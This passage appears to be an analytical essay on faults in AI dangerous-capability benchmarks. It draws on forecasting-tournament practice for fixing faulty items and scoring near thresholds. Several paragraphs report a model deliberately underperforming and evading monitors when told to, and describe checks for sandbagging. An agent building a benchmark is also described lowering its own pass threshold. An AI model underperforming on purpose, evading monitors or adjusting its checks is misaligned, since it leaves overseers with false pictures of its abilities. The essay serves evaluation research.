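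Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another security benchmark, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memorization can't explain the whole improvement.

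In a trial that OpenAI's experts supervised, Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. When they gave Astra the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first result was a false pass because it did not show that Astra could break into the browser with its normal protections, although the second result showed that it could.

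Removing credit for invalid passes can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had used unintended solutions on BrowseComp, which tests web research rather than dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of them.

### Thresholds without a clear meaning

Even a test with perfect items can leave it unclear whether a model has reached a given capability level. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone who knew everything Astra would ever do might still ask how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened".

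The evidence on Astra was mixed. In OpenAI's trials, it broke into a browser and an operating system with strong protections. Irregular, an outside security lab, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including some with previously unknown flaws, but none of its successful attacks were on fully hardened targets. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which is reasonable given the harm that missing a real danger could cause, but another company could use the same wording to justify fewer safeguards.

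The newer biology tests have numerical thresholds, but these are partly guesses. To set the thresholds for three tests of whether a model could help design dangerous organisms, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that this was difficult. Astra scored far below all three thresholds (on one of them, at most 0.45 against 0.75), so modest errors in the items or the thresholds would not have changed the result. On a fourth test it came closer, scoring 0.528 against 0.600.

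### Refusals and deliberate failure

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a question that it could have answered. Astra's results on the tacit knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Whether it passed the 80% threshold depends on how the evaluator treats the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% |
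| Assume the model would have guessed among the four options | 70% |
| Leave those questions out | 86% |
| Count them as correct | 90% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology, excludes them, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Neither method works well if a model refuses most of the test. A model that refused every question would score 100% by OpenAI's method and have no score by SecureBio's. For its Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is meant to answer questions that the standard version would refuse.

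Models can also do badly on purpose without openly refusing. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to do this. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes escape detection when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would underperform on its own.

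Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was holding back in its dangerous-capability evaluations, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another Claude model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, looking for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the model had considered either. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious cases. This can catch a model that writes about holding back, but if the model just gives a wrong answer, the transcript may look the same as one from a model that didn't know the right one.

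## Applying tournament controls to AI evaluations

If a test item is broken, the transcript may not show whether the model had the ability being tested. Forecasting tournaments limit such problems by screening questions early, deciding in advance who resolves them, and setting rules for annulment. Evaluators can adapt these controls to test items, in roughly the order below. Several benchmark makers already use some of them.

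### Write criteria a stranger could apply

Good resolution criteria let someone who has never met the question's writer decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets a similar standard for test items. Two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on an answer, and both should be able to pass the item themselves. According to Anthropic, some of METR's tasks fell short because the instructions asked for a certain score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost credit.

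Coding benchmarks use hidden tests, so whoever writes the task instructions has to decide how much to reveal about them. Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any new behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmers produced it. In one task that involved listing the applications on a Mac, agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent setup had solved the task before the researchers clarified the instructions, but all five systems shown in their example solved it afterward.

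Of 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired, 18 had defeated every earlier setup. All the frontier systems now solve 15. The extra detail may have made some of these tasks easier as well as fairer, but the result is still more direct evidence that clear wording matters than forecasting can offer, because nobody can rerun an event with a better question. The repair is often only a sentence or two, though finding out what is missing takes longer.

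### Have someone else attempt the item

Metaculus' moderators read drafts that other people wrote, but reading isn't enough for evaluation items. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, three people read each item, and reviewers first had to pass a qualifying exam based on 50 examples that OpenAI's engineers had labeled. Many faulty tests still got through. A person who has to solve an item from its text alone will notice missing information that a reader might fill in without thinking.

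Dan and colleagues used such blind attempts to check their repairs. Their whole review took two hours per task. At that rate, reviewing a 200-task test would take 400 hours, and difficult tasks could take much longer.

AI models can do some of this more cheaply. In the same project, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and original solution, and a person reviewed its flags. This process flagged 161 tasks. The researchers then ran four agent setups on every task and found another 39 by examining the failures. A reasonable approach is to have models attempt every task and people attempt a random sample, plus the tasks that models fail for no clear reason. Someone other than the task's author should also grade some answers without seeing the official grade.

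### Check that a right answer passes and a wrong one fails

Metaculus checks for questions that can realistically resolve only one way. The equivalent check for an evaluation is to submit a known correct solution and an empty one. Dan and colleagues report that on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the original solution passes all 642 tasks and an empty one fails them all. These two checks made up about 10% of the 28,801 runs in the Terminal-Bench 3 records that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied. They take little compute because no model has to solve anything.

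An empty answer is easy to reject, though. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines simulated robot tasks, including one in which the robot must place an object on a stand. The grader checks that the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the robot has received the command to open its gripper, but it doesn't check the object's height. In one test the robot passed with a computer mouse still in its gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

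Evaluators should therefore also submit nearly right answers. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmark Factory* with an AI grader on 142 coding tasks. The grader accepted every original solution and rejected every empty one, as well as solutions copied from other tasks. But when the researchers submitted only half of the files the original solution had changed, the grader accepted between 8% and 28% of these partial solutions, depending on the group of tasks.

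A correct solution that barely finishes in time is also a warning that the limit may be too tight. Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised time and memory limits where necessary to give the reference solution at least 1.5 times what it needed. None of these checks shows that the grader will accept a different correct solution, so the blind attempt comes first.

### Name an adjudicator and fix the grounds for annulment

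Metaculus can name a Resolution Council before an important question opens. An evaluator can also name in advance the person who will settle disputes about test items, preferably someone who didn't write them and doesn't work for the model's developer. Anthropic found that evaluations worked best when a dedicated team owned the core software and subject experts contributed most of the tasks. Such a team is responsible for maintenance but isn't necessarily independent.

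AI can prepare cases for the adjudicator. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and propose repairs, which the maintainers could accept or reject. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the agents flagged about 35, including 20 of those 28. Automatically deleting every flagged task would therefore have removed about 15 that the maintainers left alone and kept 8 that needed repair. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

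The evaluator should write down the grounds for annulling a task before seeing any results, as forecasting platforms do in their general rules. Suitable grounds include a reference solution that fails, two graders who disagree about the same answer, or a website that no longer works, but not a low score. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied their checks in a fixed order, so a task with two faults got the same label whoever reviewed it. They kept a separate label for tasks they couldn't settle.

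Some evaluators go further and preregister the whole study. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, describes this as best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which it wrote for outside evaluators. Evaluators plan and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start setting up the model. This requires little beyond planning time, but the recommendation isn't backed by a trial showing that preregistered evaluations are more accurate.

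### Benchmark Factory

Rules fixed in advance matter even more when software builds the test. Benchmark Factory, which Shahidi and colleagues developed at Meta, uses an AI agent to turn the company's past code changes into benchmark tasks. Another model compares each solution with the change that Meta's programmers made and scores it from 0 to 100, and the solution passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

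The system runs several models that people have already ranked by strength on each benchmark, so nobody has to label individual tasks as good or bad. It accepts a benchmark if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least 5 percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise, the agent repairs the benchmark and tries again. A round takes about 480 runs and can finish within a few hours.

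In principle, the agent could keep changing the benchmark until it produced the expected ranking. The researchers therefore set the order in which the agent tries repairs. It first revises its selection of code changes, then how it presents the tasks, and moves the pass threshold only as a last resort. It may drop a task only if the task is defective, and must state the reason as a general rule for selecting tasks. It can't change the grader or the expected ranking without outside evidence.

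The researchers adopted these rules after a mistake during development. One model scored 0% because the system had the wrong identifier for it, but the agent took the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. The system then accepted the benchmark, and the researchers had to retract it.

The finished benchmarks ranked models that had played no part in building them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, in line with their release order. When the researchers shuffled results so that no model was better than another, random new versions of a benchmark passed the checks in at most 1.4% of simulations. However, the checks can reject a sound grader. In a 52-task rerun, too few tasks separated the models, and the real grader failed under the normal rules.

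An evaluation can also rank models correctly even when some of its items are faulty. Engineers reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks and rated six poor. Of 58 grades, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong grades were failing grades, on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader expected. Faults like this can lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking doesn't reveal them. A company choosing between two coding assistants may be able to tolerate that, but a dangerous-capability threshold depends on the score itself.

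### Log, version and rescore

Evaluators often drop different items from the same test, so they should publish their reasons, even though Metaculus doesn't have to when it annuls a question. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's reported result used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's used 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks could have scored from about 72% to 76% on all 500.

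A useful log entry gives the item's number, the fault, the evidence, who decided and whether the tested model had passed. It takes a few minutes to write. For a secret test, the evaluator can publish the item's number and the type of fault without revealing the question. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that thresholds and grading methods are evidence of whether a company has met its obligations, so auditors need to be able to inspect them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but leaves the details largely open.

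Evaluations need version numbers like the ones Parallel Forecast's dictionary has, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends them. Each version should specify the time limit, which can matter as much as the tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when they greatly extended the time limit.

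After changing a test, the evaluator should rescore every model on the new version. This is easier to do fairly in an evaluation than in a tournament. Metaculus, for example, generally leaves prizes and placements unchanged even if it later corrects a resolution. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench, individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, so adding a fixed number of points to every old score would have been wrong.

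The Terminal-Bench 3 records show $105,933 of spending on agents, or about $4 for each run that used one. At that price, running 28 repaired tasks five times with each of 19 agents would cost about $11,000. If an older model is no longer available, its old score should keep the old version number.

### What checklists can and can't do

Published checklists cover many of these steps. *BetterBench* (2024) provides one for developers to use while building a benchmark, and they must submit it to have the benchmark listed on the project's website. The paper describes the checklist as a minimum that doesn't guarantee high quality. It also asks developers not to game the assessment, for example by updating the date of their last code check without checking that the code works.

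In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary. The international network's document builds on this draft but doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret its results, so a company can't use that document to decide what to do with a score near a threshold.

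A checklist takes little effort to use and helps people remember things. But an author who is asked whether the instructions are clear will probably say yes, having written them. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist found faults in most of the benchmarks it examined, which is good evidence that a checklist can help outsiders who inspect the tasks themselves, but weaker evidence that it helps developers who fill in a form about their own work.

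### Audit passes as well as failures

People usually examine failures because they want to know why a model failed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that the benchmarks had marked as failures. The paper acknowledges that this review can reveal wrongly failed attempts but not wrongly passed ones.

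An audit that reviews only failures can leave a score unchanged or raise it, but can never lower it. If a model has P passes and F failures, and a share a of the passes and a share b of the failures are wrong, the correct number of passes is

P(1 − a) + Fb.

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, but 10% of the passes and 20% of the failures are graded incorrectly. The correct score is 70 − 7 + 6 = 69%, so the original score was almost right. An evaluator who corrected only the failures would report 76%.

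Correcting an evaluation can change its scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95%. All the faults Anthropic lists would have lowered the score, and the list doesn't show whether any tasks were wrongly marked as passed.

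Reviewing passes can change results as much as reviewing failures. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that blocked access to leaked solutions, turning 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Reviewing only passes, as the TestJack audit did, biases scores downward. A company has more reason to review failures if it wants to advertise a high coding score, and more reason to review passes if it wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

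The remedy is to draw random samples from both groups and hide the official grade from the reviewers. If they check 60 passes and find none wrong, the true share of wrong passes could still be about 5%, so a small sample is better for estimating error rates than for finding every error. In a full review of *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, five reviewers checked all 1,000 items and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. But they corrected more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 of the 497 unsafe items. Whether the full review was worth the effort depends on which of these labels people use.

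### A score near the threshold

Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks on a dangerous-capability evaluation with a threshold of 65%. Reviewers flag 20 tasks as possibly defective, and the model passed 4 of them. The score depends on what the evaluator does with the flagged tasks:

| Treatment of the 20 flagged tasks | Passes | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original grades | 120 | 200 | 60.0% |
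| Drop them | 116 | 180 | 64.4% |
| Count them all as failures | 116 | 200 | 58.0% |
| Count them all as passes | 136 | 200 | 68.0% |

Dropping the 20 tasks is equivalent to assuming that the model would have passed about 13 of them if they had been sound. The model needs 14 to reach the threshold. A report that gave only the 64.4% would suggest that the model had fallen just short, even though the evaluator doesn't know whether it did.

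The evaluator should report all four figures and say that the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below 65%. Until someone settles the flagged tasks, the company should apply the safeguards it would use for a model above the threshold. If 65% were instead the minimum standard for a useful product, the same uncertainty would be a reason not to say the model had met it.

At two hours per task, settling the 20 flags would take 40 hours. The adjudicator shouldn't know which tasks the model passed or how close it is to the threshold. Suppose six flags turn out to be mistaken, and the model had passed one of those tasks. The team repairs another nine tasks and reruns the model on them, and it passes seven. The last five tasks can't be repaired, so the adjudicator annuls them.

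The model now has 116 + 1 + 7 = 124 passes on 195 tasks, or 63.6%. Its score on all 200 would be between 62%, if it had failed all five annulled tasks, and 64.5%, if it had passed them all. Both are below the threshold, so the evaluator can now report that the model is below it on this test, provided the other 180 grades are correct. A two-sided audit of those grades would test that.

These bounds don't account for sampling error. If the tasks are a sample of a broader skill, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a cautious company would still consider 63.6% too close to 65% to be reassuring.

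### Where the comparison breaks down

Before using a test, an evaluator can run a correct solution through the grader and catch many faults that a forecasting platform would discover only after an event. Metaculus couldn't check its question about Russian mobilization this way, because the check would have required an actual mobilization.

However, a benchmark can develop faults after it passes review. People and AI systems reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, and its makers tested it for ways to cheat. Yet 12 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues helped repair had problems because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Evaluators should rerun reference solutions on a schedule to catch such faults. New models also find valid solutions that nobody anticipated, much as a forecasting question can have an outcome that its criteria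 don't cover.

Forecasters have a personal reason to look for flaws and can complain about them in public. Open benchmarks also receive public scrutiny. Within months of its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had over 50 open reports of faulty tasks, and outside audits and public reports had already identified about half of the 28 tasks that needed repair. The public can't check a secret biology test this way. Its developer could pay outside experts to attempt the questions under a confidentiality agreement, with a bonus for each fault the adjudicator confirms, but they would still be a handful of people the developer had chosen.

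AI reviewers can only partly replace outsiders who report faults. Buchanan and colleagues also tried their workflow on 34 tasks from another collection, where people checked every task. The agents flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were defective. They missed a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark and a Humanity's Last Exam question with two plausible answers. Outsiders can't report faults like these when a test of biological knowledge is kept secret.

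Biased annulment also harms AI evaluations differently from tournaments. It gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, but a model usually doesn't know which items the evaluator will annul, so the bias distorts its score without changing its answers. The model's developer, however, may know the rules very well.

### Hard items, motivated deletion and cost

One objection to annulment is that it removes the hardest items. This happened to some extent with SWE-bench. By the reviewers' estimates, about 22% of the original tasks would take a developer more than an hour, but only 9% of those in SWE-bench Verified would, even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the loss of hard tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

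Letting any one of three reviewers reject an item, as OpenAI did, can discard many sound items. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound items, independently of the others, this rule removes 27% of the sound items. Requiring two of the three to agree would remove about 3%, but would let more defective items through. Repairing items is better than either rule if there is time. Of the 28 tasks repaired for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19 were classed as hard, and deleting them would have made the benchmark much easier.

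A 0% pass rate should lead to a review of the task, not automatic annulment. Anthropic says that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken, but most such tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 records seemed solvable.

People may also delete items to get the score they want. Fixed grounds for removal and an adjudicator who can't see the results make this harder, and the bounds make it easier to spot. If a developer with 120 passes on 200 tasks annuls 20 of its model's failures, the headline score rises from 60% to 66.7%, but the lower bound stays at 60%. Readers can also check how many flags the reviewers rejected. Dan and colleagues left 43 of their 200 flagged tasks unchanged, which suggests a flag wasn't enough to get a task removed.

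Cost is the most practical objection. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 404 hours of engineering work on SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $40,000. Terminal-Bench 3, a project of similar size, spent $105,933 on running agents, so the engineering work would cost less than half as much. But $40,000 is still a lot of money for a small team, and virology specialists may charge more and be harder to find.

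Not every test needs the full procedure. A team with 40 hours could run the reference and empty solutions on every item, write down its grounds for annulling items, and spend most of the remaining time reviewing flagged items. If no combination of rulings on those items could move the score across the threshold, the team could use that time to check a random sample of the other passes and failures instead.
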